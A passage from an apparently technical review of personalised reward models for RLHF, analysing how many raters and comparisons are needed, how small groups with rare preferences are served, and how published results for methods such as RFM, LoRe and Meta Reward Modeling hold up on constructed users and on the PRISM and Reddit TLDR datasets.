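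Even when a distribution can be identified in principle, estimating it can take an impractical number of people. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of people sufficient to estimate $G$ grows in proportion to the number of features $d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the third moment, which describes lopsidedness such as a small group far to one side, the sufficient number grows with $d^2$ if each person answers three questions, but with $(d+1)^{11}$ if each answers two. With 32 features, $(d+1)^{11}$ is about $5 \times 10^{16}$. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need far fewer people, but asking each rater more questions clearly helps.

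Without the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of known features, one comparison per person may not be enough to identify even the average. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) let each person's utilities be anything between 0 and 1 and study how many times a developer must repeat the same comparison with the same person to rank AI models by average utility. If the smallest gap between two models' averages is $\Delta$, any method must be able to repeat a comparison a number of times that grows with $\log(1/\Delta)$, and three of their methods achieve this rate. One of the three stops at random and needs only a constant number of repeats on average. Existing data often has too few repeats even for that method. For example, a January 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, has 240,000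 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Tests also show that personalised models are less accurate when they have few comparisons per person. On a personalised version of the Arena data, *P-GenRM* reached 60% accuracy with one comparison per user, 65% with two and 73% with three, while a fourth brought no improvement. P-GenRM is a language model that writes a description of the user's preferences, so it can draw on general knowledge about people. An RFM has to estimate its weights from the answers alone, and with one comparison from each new user, it was right only 55% of the time.

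A sensible plan is to ask each rater just enough questions to estimate their weights and use the remaining comparisons to add raters. Suppose each rater needs to make twice as many comparisons as there are features. With 32 features, 6,000 comparisons are enough for 93 raters, and there is a 15% chance that none of them belongs to a group making up 2% of the population. With six features, the same number of comparisons is enough for 500 raters, who would almost certainly include someone from that group, but six features may be too few to represent the group's criterion.

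### From the average to a small group

The bound limits an average over the whole population. Suppose a group has share $q$ both in the population and among the raters, and write "gap" for the amount by which the true error exceeds the error on the training data. Then

$$L_D - L_S = q \cdot \text{gap}_{\text{group}} + (1-q)\cdot \text{gap}_{\text{rest}}.$$

If the gap is zero for everyone else, the whole difference falls on the group, and the group's gap can reach the bound divided by $q$. With $\delta = 0.05$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.02$ and a very large number of comparisons per rater, this gives:

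| Raters | Bound on the average | Possible gap for a 5% group | Possible gap for a 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.074 | 1.48 | 3.71 |
| 600 | 0.018 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 1,500 | 0.011 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 3,603 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

No loss can exceed 1, so with 60 raters the bound guarantees nothing for either group. Even with 600 raters, a model that is wrong 20% of the time for the raters from the 5% group could be wrong 56% of the time for the group as a whole, which is worse than guessing. The gap between those error rates could be even larger if the model does better for everyone else than the training data suggests, because the two groups' gaps would partly cancel in the average.

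Dividing by $q$ is pessimistic, however, because the group's raters are a random sample of the group, so Proposition 1 also applies to them directly. A pool of 600 raters contains about 30 members of a 5% group. If the between-rater variance inside the group is also 0.02, the bound for the group is 0.12 instead of 0.36. A pool of 60 contains only about three members, and the bound is 0.88, which is nearly useless. The guarantee for a group therefore depends mainly on how many of its members are among the raters.

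Even a perfect estimate would not ensure that the group does well. Proposition 2 compares the trained model with the model in its class that has the lowest average loss. In the squared-error example with two features, that lowest-loss model leaves out C no matter how many raters there are.

### Recruiting more raters from small groups

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes the common recommendation that developers choose raters who reflect the diversity of the target population. If that means matching population shares, a 5% group gets 30 places out of 600. An extra rater lowers the bound much more for a group that has few, so giving this group 150 places instead cuts its direct bound from 0.12 to 0.04, while the bound for everyone else, who drop from 570 raters to 450, rises only from 0.018 to 0.021.

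Oversampling also raises the group's share of the raters to 25%, so the average training loss estimates the loss in a population where the group's share is 25% instead of 5%. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each of the group's comparisons by $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$ and on everyone else's by $0.95/0.75 \approx 1.27$. The weighted average then estimates the loss in the original population, with more precise information about the group.

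The correction requires knowing the group's true share. A census may provide this for an age group or a country, but it may not be possible to work it out from the comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pooled comparisons do not determine the sizes of groups defined by their favourite response.

Whether to make the correction depends on why the developer oversampled. With too few features, a corrected loss still favours the criteria that many people hold, so the model doesn't learn C. Without the correction, the model can learn C, but only by dropping another criterion. In the example, training keeps C only if raters who care about it make up more than 27% of the pool, and it then drops B, which 35% of the real population care about. With a third feature, the model doesn't have to drop any criterion, and oversampling makes C easier to learn. If the share of raters who care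 about C rises from 5% to 25%, the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ also rises, and the factor $1/\tilde\nu$ in the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues falls from 20 to 4.

Leaving the loss uncorrected is less risky with shared features than with a single reward model. A single model would move everybody's reward towards the oversampled group's preferences. An RFM still fits each new user's weights to that user's own choices, so the weight on the table feature can be zero for someone who doesn't mind tables. Barreto and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by drawing raters and new users from populations with different mixes of likes and dislikes. Both models became less accurate, but the single reward model lost much more accuracy, especially when the raters disagreed with one another more than the users did.

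Some datasets already deliberately depart from population shares. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 respondents to an international values survey from each of 20 countries, so Zimbabwe counts as much as India. Within each country, they matched the population's mix of sex, age and education. They then used language models to turn the survey answers into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. Equal quotas guarantee that every chosen country is included, but a group that makes up 2% of a country and isn't defined by sex, age or education still has a 13% chance of being absent from that country's 100 respondents.

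A developer can set quotas only for groups that someone has thought of, and a quota helps represent a criterion only if people in the group are more likely than others to hold it. Suppose 2% of the general population strongly dislike tables but 60% of screen-reader users do. On average, twenty extra raters from the general population would add 0.4 people who strongly dislike tables, while twenty extra screen-reader users would add 12.

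## Experiments with constructed users

Nobody can list all the criteria real raters use, so it is hard to tell whether a reward model has missed one. Constructed users avoid this problem because researchers set the criteria and use a formula to compute every choice. Barreto and colleagues tested RFM mainly on constructed users.

### Thirteen criteria and perfectly consistent raters

They took prompts and pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of language-model responses, with 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. A program scored each response on 13 criteria:

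- its length, average sentence length and average word length
- its shares of vowels, punctuation marks and alliterating words
- its shares of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns
- its shares of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt, antonyms of them, or the same words

Barreto and colleagues expected length to be easy to learn, parts of speech harder, and synonyms and antonyms hardest. RFM did not receive scores for these properties and had to learn its own features from the choices.

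Each user gives every criterion a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) and always picks the response with the higher total. By default, a user likes each criterion with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The researchers drew between 20 and 100 raters for training and another 500 as new users.

The training data was far better than real data. Training ran for 6,000 steps of 32 comparisons, with each comparison assigned to a random rater. Each of the 60 raters therefore made about 3,200 comparisons, while the median rater in Community Alignment made 67. The constructed raters also never clicked carelessly.

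Real tastes may be this opposed for some kinds of items but not others. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compared models of individual taste on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, people differed in how much they valued each quality, but the paper detected no difference in which end of it they preferred. For artworks, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on a scale from abstract to figurative, close to the 30% who dislike each criterion in the RFM experiment. But the artwork raters' weights varied continuously instead of taking two values, and far fewer people leaned the opposite way when a different sample judged the same artworks.

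### How accurate RFM was for new users

An ordinary reward model, trained on the same comparisons without rater labels, predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices. RFM with 32 features did better once it had enough comparisons from each user:

| Comparisons from the new user | RFM's accuracy | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | ±2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% | ±1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | ±0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% | ±1.8 |
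| 30 | 76.6% | ±7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% | ±3.3 |
| 70 | 78.4% | ±2.2 |
| 90 | 79.0% | ±1.7 |

With five comparisons or fewer, personalisation made predictions worse. A developer could avoid this by starting from the average rater's weights and moving away from them only as evidence grows. People with unusual tastes would then have to answer more questions before the model fitted them. The interval at 30 comparisons is so wide that the gain from 30 to 90 may be partly chance.

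Since the users are perfectly consistent, a perfect model could reach 100%. The slow improvement after 30 comparisons suggests that some of the remaining errors come from features that only roughly match the 13 criteria. The short adaptation run may also have left some weights poorly fitted.

Accuracy for new users rose with the number of raters. The researchers lengthened training in proportion, so each rater made about the same number of comparisons and 100 raters supplied five times as much data as 20. The improvement could therefore come from more raters, more comparisons, or both. Accuracy for the raters themselves tended to fall as their number grew, because the same features had to fit more people.

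Both models did better when people agreed more. Disagreement made the ordinary model much worse but barely affected RFM with at least 32 features.

RFM also selected better responses than the ordinary model. For each test prompt, two larger Gemma models each generated 20 candidates, and RFM and the ordinary model each selected one. Judged by the user's true reward, RFM's selection was better more often than it was worse, and its share of wins grew with the number of candidates. This was true even though the candidates came from different language models than the training responses.

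### The minority inside the experiment

The published accuracies are averages over the 500 new users, but we can estimate how the ordinary model treats different ones. Suppose the 13 criteria vary independently and equally. The average rater likes all of them mildly, so the best single reward adds them up with equal weights. The agreement formula then gives:

| Criteria the user likes | Share of users | Best agreement with a single reward model |
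|---|---|---|
| 12 of 13 | 5% | 82% |
| 9 of 13 | 23% | 63% |
| 6 of 13 | 4% | 48% |
| 4 of 13 | 0.3% | 37% |

Averaged over all users, this is about 64%, close to the ordinary model's 62.6%. So the ordinary model had probably learned nearly everything a single reward could, and its errors came from treating everyone alike.

Of the 500 users, 31 (about 6%) dislike more criteria than they like. The ordinary model should do worse than guessing for these users. RFM should predict their preferences about as well as anyone else's, because on average 18 of the 60 raters share any given dislike and the other 42 help to train the same feature. This is good evidence that pooling can help people with a rare combination of tastes, though the evidence would be stronger if the paper reported accuracy for this group separately.

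### Refitting an ordinary reward model

Barreto and colleagues used the same constructed users when they refitted an ordinary reward model's last layer to each new user. With ten comparisons per user, the results were:

| Model | Rater labels in training | Weights fitted per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | no | none | 62.6% |
| The same model with its last layer refitted | no | 1,024 | 62.9% |
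| RFM | yes | 32 | 70.5% |

This comparison is the most informative in the paper because all three models start from the same Gemma model and learn from the same raters. Refitting produced no measurable improvement, which the researchers attribute to the missing rater labels.

But fitting 1,024 weights to ten comparisons could explain much of the gap on its own. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only produce combinations of the feature differences it has seen, and ten comparisons supply only ten. If there are $d$ independent and equally variable features, the best such combination typically has a correlation of about $\sqrt{10/d}$ with the user's true reward. This correlation is 0.56 for 32 features, which allows 69% agreement, and 0.10 for 1,024 features, which allows 53%.

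So even if the ordinary model's 1,024 internal numbers contained all 13 criteria, ten comparisons would be too few to find them. The refitted model probably reached 62.9% because those numbers vary most along the average rater's taste, which makes that taste easy to recover. The experiment shows that developers can't personalise an ordinary reward model by refitting its last layer with so few comparisons. It doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF discards the information about how people differ or only makes it hard to find.

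### Comparisons with other ways to adapt

RFM also beat a non-linear design. This design passes the frozen model's output through a small neural network, which is trained together with the new users' weights. With ten comparisons per user, versions with three and five hidden layers were right 55% and 52% of the time, respectively. With 100 comparisons they reached 57% and 56%, below the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that these networks had too many parameters for so little data.

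The researchers also put ten of a user's choices into the prompts of two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one. Both did about as well as chance. They did better for a user who cared only about helpfulness, but the examples didn't help. Gemini was right 63% of the time without them and 62% with them. So the models seem to have relied on their existing standards for a good answer. Both date from 2024, and newer models might well use the examples better.

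RFM performed about as well as variational preference learning (VPL), which compresses a user's comparisons into a short code and feeds it to the reward model. RFM scored 61.6% and VPL scored 61.5%. This test used only four raters, each caring about a single quality such as honesty, and tested the models on those same raters, so it doesn't show how well either method works for new users.

### When raters and users come from different populations

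In the test of mismatched populations, each new user liked any given criterion with probability 0.65, while the researchers varied this probability for the 60 raters. The ordinary model lost more accuracy than RFM, and its loss grew as the raters' probability approached 0.5. At 0.5, the raters' tastes cancel out, so a single reward model learns little except the chance imbalances among those 60 people, even though most new users still like most criteria. RFM's loss did not grow in the same way, since raters with opposing tastes are good training data for its features.

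For minorities, the more worrying mismatch is the reverse, in which nearly all raters share a taste that many users don't. The matrix $G$ indicates what to expect. If raters like each criterion with probability $p$, one eigenvalue belongs to the taste they share, the sum of all 13 criteria, and the other 12 belong to the ways they differ:

| $p$ for the raters | Average number of the 60 who dislike a given criterion | Eigenvalue for the shared taste | Each of the other 12 |
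|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
| 0.9375 | about 4 | 10.2 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |

When all raters are identical, a single feature explains all their choices, and RFM is hardly better than an ordinary reward model. Under the same independence assumption, that feature matches the new users' choices only about 60% of the time.

RFM can still learn all 13 criteria in principle from nearly uniform raters, such as those in the third row, but its success would depend heavily on having so many consistent comparisons from each rater. Four dissenters who make 3,200 comparisons each provide about 13,000 in total, while at 50 each they would provide 200. Good results with nearly uniform constructed raters would therefore not carry over to a real pool with four dissenters.

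### Reward models in place of people

Preferences about vowels and adverbs are artificial, so Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, as the users. They used eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, a public dataset whose responses come with scores from ten reward models. In each round, one reward model served as the new user and the rest as the raters. With 50 comparisons from the new user, RFM matched or significantly beat both the ordinary model and the refitted one in most cases.

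This design could in principle reveal a missing criterion, since the held-out reward model might reward something that none of the others do. But the reward models agreed so often that the researchers removed every pair on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. This removed every pair on which the held-out model disagreed with all the others. On each remaining pair, at least two of the reward models serving as raters agree with it.

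The researchers expect RFM's advantage to be greater with real people, because each reward model averages over many raters, which hides some of their disagreement. That seems plausible, but the averaging would also have weakened any criterion that only a few raters held.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM with many more users. Each user's reward was a weighted average of the ten reward models' scores, and the user preferred the best of eight responses to the worst. The researchers created 1,000 raters with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 new users with nine each. They varied how diverse the users were, from people who each follow nearly a single reward model to people with more mixed tastes. The table gives accuracy for new users:

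| Method | Very diverse users | Moderately diverse | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

LoRe halved the single reward model's error rate for the two more diverse populations, while the other two personalised methods barely improved on it. Lee and colleagues later repeated the test with a smaller language model and report that their own method beat both LoRe and PReF. All these accuracies are high partly because the best of eight responses is usually easy to tell from the worst, whereas real comparisons include many pairs that are harder to tell apart.

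LoRe's result also bears on the refitted last layer, because its features come from a frozen reward model trained without rater labels. That model's internal numbers contained enough information to tell users apart. Labelled comparisons from 1,000 raters showed which few combinations of those numbers mattered, and nine comparisons were then enough for a new user. However, the users' tastes came from other reward models, which probably respond to much the same qualities as the frozen one. A reward model may contain no information about vowels or synonyms. Researchers could test this by training a LoRe-style map on Barreto and colleagues' ordinary model, using their 60 labelled raters. Accuracy near 70% with ten comparisons would mean that ordinary training had kept the information.

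None of the new users in the PersonalLLM test had a rare criterion. In the most diverse population, nearly everyone followed one of ten reward models, so each new user had nearly the same preferences as roughly 100 raters.

### How to test a missing criterion

In the main RFM experiment, too, every new user cares about the same 13 criteria as the raters, so it tests rare weights on common criteria. Researchers could test a missing criterion instead by setting all raters' weights on one criterion, such as the share of synonyms, to zero while new users still like or dislike it. They could then repeat the experiment with one, three, six and 30 of the 60 raters set to care about that criterion, to see how many such raters RFM needs.

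They would also have to change the new users. Suppose RFM represents the other 12 criteria as well as it represented all 13 after 90 comparisons, when it was right 79% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.79 between fitted and true reward. If the missing criterion is independent of the rest, we should expect:

| New user | Share of reward variance from the missing criterion | Ceiling with perfect features for the rest | Expected accuracy for RFM |
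|---|---|---|---|
| Cares equally about all 13 | 8% | 91% | 77% |
| Cares as much about the missing one as about the rest together | 50% | 75% | 69% |
| Cares only about the missing one | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With the original kind of user, removing a criterion would lower accuracy by less than two points, about the width of the published margin of error. The test therefore needs some users who care strongly about the missing criterion, with their results reported separately. It should also cover easy criteria, such as length, and hard ones, such as synonyms. The underlying language model may already represent length so prominently that a feature for it appears by accident, which is less likely for synonyms.

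The closest experiments from 2026 each change something else. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study new people whose weights need not resemble any in the training data, but they assume that everyone shares the same known features. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer, which reads a person's choices and predicts the next one, can keep making errors however many choices it sees. Also giving it the time each choice took can remove these errors. RFM doesn't have this problem because it fits each person's weights separately by logistic regression, which recovers them from enough varied choices. Both methods would fail if a feature that affects a person's choices were missing.

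*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a missing criterion. In simulated driving and robot tasks, it tests new users whose rewards fall outside the range in the training data, and reports higher accuracy than VPL. In the version without rater labels, a network first learns to represent whole sequences of movement without preference data. PCA then finds the main directions in which the compared sequences differ. Reversing a choice only flips the sign of a difference, which hardly affects these directions, so they mostly describe how behaviour varies rather than what raters like. Such features could cover a criterion that no rater held, if behaviour varies enough along it. This is harder for language, because responses differ in many ways and a rare criterion may account for very little of the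 variation.

*PAFO* provides the most direct evidence on criteria that a few raters hold. One of its tests gives each of 500 constructed users a favourite style of response. An academic style is the favourite of 60% of the users, a business style of 25%, and three other styles, including literary and entertaining ones, of 5% each. The other test uses 100 PersonalLLM users and treats the 15 whose choices the other users agree with least as the minority. The personalised models in these tests include GPO, a transformer that reads a user's earlier choices, and P-RLHF, which learns a set of numbers for each user and adds them to the language model's input.

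| Model | Styles: minority | Styles: majority | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 31% | 79% | 57% | 88% |
| VPL | 31% | 77% | 50% | 87% |
| GPO | 34% | 78% | 34% | 89% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 78% | 70% | 89% |

VPL and GPO barely helped the minority styles, and on PersonalLLM they served the minority worse than the single reward model did. P-RLHF helped minorities a great deal in both tests but still left them 19 points behind on PersonalLLM and 9 points behind in the other test. Group size is probably not the main cause of the PersonalLLM gap, because the users there divide roughly evenly among the ten reward models. The minority's tastes overlap less with other people's, so other people's comparisons help them less.

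These results support the worry that joint training learns rare criteria less well, but they don't show how well RFM or LoRe would do, because *PAFO* tested neither. Of the four methods, P-RLHF is the most similar to these two, because it also learns a set of numbers for each labelled rater. All the test users had also supplied training data, whereas a new user with a literary taste would depend entirely on what the model had learned from the 25 users who shared that taste, each with 20 comparisons.

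## Experiments with real raters

Most tests of personalised reward models on real people use two public datasets that record who made each comparison.

The Reddit TLDR dataset contains Reddit posts, pairs of summaries, and workers' choices between them. Bose and colleagues took the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons and treated 20 as raters and 20 as new users. These workers made thousands of comparisons each, but the researchers trained on only 100 or 150 per rater and fitted each new user on 50, to imitate scarcer data.

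PRISM has many more people and far less data from each. Its participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. Bose and colleagues kept the people with at least six conversations and split them into 643 raters and 643 new users. They fit each new user's weights from only 3.87 comparisons on average.

### LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM

LoRe predicted 71.0% of the new PRISM users' choices, against 61.0% for a single reward model. The other two personalised methods, VPL and PAL, did slightly worse than the single model. On Reddit TLDR, LoRe's lead for new users was two to six points.

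A ten-point gain from fewer than four comparisons per person would be remarkable. Barreto and colleagues tested RFM on constructed users who never contradicted themselves. Even with five comparisons from each of these users, RFM was less accurate than a single model, and it needed ten to gain eight points.

Two other groups have since rerun LoRe on both datasets, in *One Adapts to Any* (January 2026) and Lee et al. (April 2026). The table gives accuracy for new users, with 100 training comparisons per rater on Reddit TLDR.

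| Test | PRISM: single model | PRISM: LoRe | TLDR: single model | TLDR: LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 61.0% |

In both reruns, LoRe did slightly worse than the single model on PRISM and slightly better on Reddit TLDR. The researchers who ran them were promoting their own methods and had equally little reason to tune LoRe or the single model carefully, so poor tuning doesn't easily explain why LoRe did worse on PRISM.

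The single model probably accounts for part of the disagreement. The 643 raters supplied about 2,500 training comparisons in total, but even a single reward model on top of the frozen network has 4,096 weights to fit. It can therefore memorise the training data, so its accuracy on new people depends heavily on when training stops. *One Adapts to Any* used a frozen reward model from the same series and the same rule for selecting people, but its single model scored three points higher. A weak single-model baseline could therefore explain about three of the ten points.

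LoRe's own drop from 71.0% to 63.1% remains to be explained. The number of features is unlikely to explain it. Bose and colleagues used validation to choose a number between 2 and 50, but in the two later papers the exact number made little difference to the new methods. Lee and colleagues also prepared the data differently. They turned every interaction in a conversation into a comparison between the highest- and lowest-scored responses, which gave them 9.6 comparisons to fit each new user. But having more comparisons per person should have helped LoRe. They also retrained a small language model instead of using a frozen reward model.

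The 71.0% figure comes from the April 2025 version of the paper. Bose and colleagues also presented LoRe at an ICML workshop that year. Until someone reproduces the figure, it is safer to assume that LoRe does about as well as a single reward model on PRISM.

### A learned starting point

*One Adapts to Any* proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which uses the same weighted sum of shared features but trains it differently. The idea is to practise adaptation during training:

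1. Split each rater's comparisons into a small set, with 10% of them, and a large set with the rest.
2. Start from weights $w_0$ that are the same for everyone, and take one gradient step on the small set to get the rater's own weights.
3. Measure the loss of these adapted weights on the large set, and change both $w_0$ and the features to reduce it.

Training for a new user then starts from $w_0$ and takes a few steps on that user's comparisons. The features and $w_0$ are chosen to work well after those few steps.

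The method also gives more influence to raters whom the model still fits badly after adaptation. It multiplies each rater's loss $L$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the median loss in the current batch and $\gamma$ is 0.5. In the main experiments a batch contains two raters. If their losses are 0.5 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7, the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60, so the emphasis is fairly mild.

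Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.2% of new users' choices on PRISM, one percentage point more than the single model, and 69.6% on Reddit TLDR, nearly two points more. Some of this accuracy comes from a newer frozen reward model. With the older one, which most competing methods used, it scored 64.9% and 69.0%.

It's not clear how much of the remaining gain comes from personalisation. The example in the code released with *One Adapts to Any* adapts the weights to a new user in five steps with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so each weight moves by only about 0.005. If the two starting weights are both near 1 and the features are independent and equally variable, this changes the predicted choice in about one pair out of 600. (If the starting weights are much smaller, the adaptation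 matters more.)

An ablation also suggests that staying close to the shared starting point works well on PRISM. When the researchers dropped the practice runs and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's. With so few comparisons, it is hard to do better than a good average. Staying close to that average suits most new users, but someone whose tastes are the opposite of most people's starts far from the right weights, and a few small steps will not reach them.

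Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorisation, matches each user to preference types learned from the raters. It scored 61.6% for new users on PRISM, against 60.2% for the single model. Its lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when the new user had made only one comparison. Over all PRISM users, its predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the single model. More realistic probabilities may help an unusual user even when the predictions are no more accurate, because a system can ask another question when a prediction is close to 50%.

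### Why two features were enough

In Meta Reward Modeling, adding a second feature helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Raters' preferences may be that simple, there may be too little data to reveal more, or training may be missing criteria that some raters use.

Simple preferences are a plausible explanation for Reddit TLDR. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the dataset's five busiest workers. At least one of the five disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, yet each worker's choices matched the majority's 81% to 87% of the time. These figures overstate the agreement because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people choosing at random would match it 69% of the time. Still, a single model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right far more often than the 60% to 70% that reward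 models achieve on this dataset. Most of these models' errors are therefore probably failures to predict the majority's choice, which more personal features would not fix.

On PRISM, too little data is the more likely explanation, because fewer than ten comparisons aren't enough to estimate many weights. With 40 simulated comparisons per new user, Shenfeld and colleagues' model kept improving up to about six features. But simulated people may be more consistent than real ones, so more data from real people might not have the same effect.

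When Lee and colleagues increased the size of their language model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, overall accuracy on PRISM rose only from 60.9% to 61.6%.

None of this rules out a missing criterion. If a third feature raised accuracy from 50% to 70% for the 2% of users who needed it, average accuracy would rise by 0.4 points. Meta Reward Modeling's results on PRISM varied by about that much between random splits of the data, so the improvement would be easy to overlook. And if new users' weights barely move from the starting point, extra features cannot help an unusual user, whatever they measure.

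### The worst-served tenth

*One Adapts to Any* also reports results for the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy. For these users, Meta Reward Modeling was right 37.9% of the time, and 37.2% without the extra emphasis on badly fitted raters. This looks like strong evidence of a neglected minority, since both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing.

The accuracy measured for each person depends partly on luck, especially when there are few test comparisons. Lee and colleagues had an average of 9.1 test comparisons for each new PRISM user. The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons, so setting aside half of each person's data would give about that many.

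Suppose that every user has nine test comparisons and that the model has a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly, whoever the user is. By chance, it will get three or fewer right for 5.4% of users and exactly four right for another 11.8%. The lowest-scoring tenth of users consists of everyone in the first group and some of the second. The model's accuracy for this tenth is 37.1%, even though no user is harder to predict than any other.

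The same calculation works for larger shares of the users:

| New PRISM users with the lowest accuracy | Meta Reward Modeling | Without the emphasis | Identical users, nine comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| All | 64.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

The match is so close that the published figures provide no evidence that the model serves some users worse than others, though they don't rule this out. If 5% of users had a true accuracy of 35%, the lowest tenth would score about 33%, so such a group would probably be visible. A group of 1% with the same accuracy would lower the lowest tenth's score by less than a point.

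The result depends on the number of test comparisons per user. If all users were identical, the lowest tenth would score 40% with 12 comparisons each, which would leave room for some real differences. With four each, the lowest tenth would score 21%. Bose and colleagues had only about four per user, so *One Adapts to Any* almost certainly extracted more comparisons from the same conversations. This is another sign that the two papers prepared PRISM differently.

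The emphasis also raised the lowest tenth's accuracy by 0.7 points, but its benefit to them is smaller than it looks. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, and a general rise of that size would by itself lift the lowest tenth by about as much. Concentrating on the worst-fitted 10% of raters in each batch, instead of the worst-fitted half, lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst-served users.

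A better test would use half of each person's test comparisons to find the worst-served users and the other half to measure their accuracy. If these users were only unlucky in the first half, their accuracy in the second would be about 65%. Reddit TLDR suits this test better because each new user has more than a thousand test comparisons, so luck would shift a person's accuracy by only a percentage point or two. However, it has only 20 new users, so the worst-served tenth would be two people.

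### Unusual raters and inconsistent raters

A model can also have low accuracy for someone because that person's answers are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same PRISM rater. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median rater's scores differed by that much on 56% of their pairs, so raters with many pairs must have been much more consistent than those with few.

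In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, response and model were the same. The researchers judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. For example, one person scored the same simple reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or carelessness and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

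These cases probably make PRISM's comparisons look less reliable than they are. The prompts that people repeat word for word likely include many greetings, which give them little to have a preference about. Scores can also change without changing a comparison. Someone who scores every response 20 points lower on the second day still ranks them in the same order.

Asking raters the same questions twice would tell Femi apart from an indifferent person. It would also show how accurate a model could be for each rater. Suppose a person has a fixed preference for each pair but answers against it with probability $e$, independently each time. They give the same answer twice with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, and no model can predict more than a share $1-e$ of their answers. If someone repeats 68% of their answers, then $e$ is 0.2 and the ceiling is 80%. If someone repeats only half of them, the ceiling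 is 50%. A model with 50% accuracy is therefore 30 percentage points below the ceiling for the first person, but at the ceiling for the second.

Even when raters are never asked the same question twice, accuracy well below 50% for a rater is evidence that they are not answering at random, because a model cannot be systematically wrong about random answers. But distinguishing a true accuracy of 35% from 50% takes about 85 test comparisons at the usual statistical standards, and PRISM provides about nine per rater.

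Giving more influence to raters with high loss doesn't separate the two groups either. *One Adapts to Any* describes its hard-to-learn users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". A consistent rater with a rare criterion has a high loss only until the model learns a feature for that criterion. A rater who answers at random has an expected loss of at least 0.693 on held-out comparisons however long training lasts, so the method keeps emphasising a rater it can't learn from.

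Variational reward factorisation explicitly estimates how uncertain it is about each user, but this estimate has a similar limitation. The encoder turns each comparison into a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and combines them (separately for each dimension) as

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The second formula doesn't contain the means, so four comparisons, each with variance 1, give a combined variance of 0.25 whether they agree or contradict one another. Contradictory answers can still affect the predictions by moving $\mu_u$ to a point between the preference types, which spreads the user's weights over several features.

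Removing inconsistent raters before training can skew the opinions that remain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and removed many of the more lenient opinions. Some of this may be a side effect of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Raters' demographics and ideology explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so such a filter would not obviously exclude a particular demographic group.

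Some raters are consistent but understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. The paper treats this as a fault in the questionnaire that personalisation shouldn't be used to fix. That makes sense when the aim is to measure one agreed quality. But if the aim is to give people responses they like, the second rater's choices are still useful evidence of what that rater likes.

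### Direct measurements

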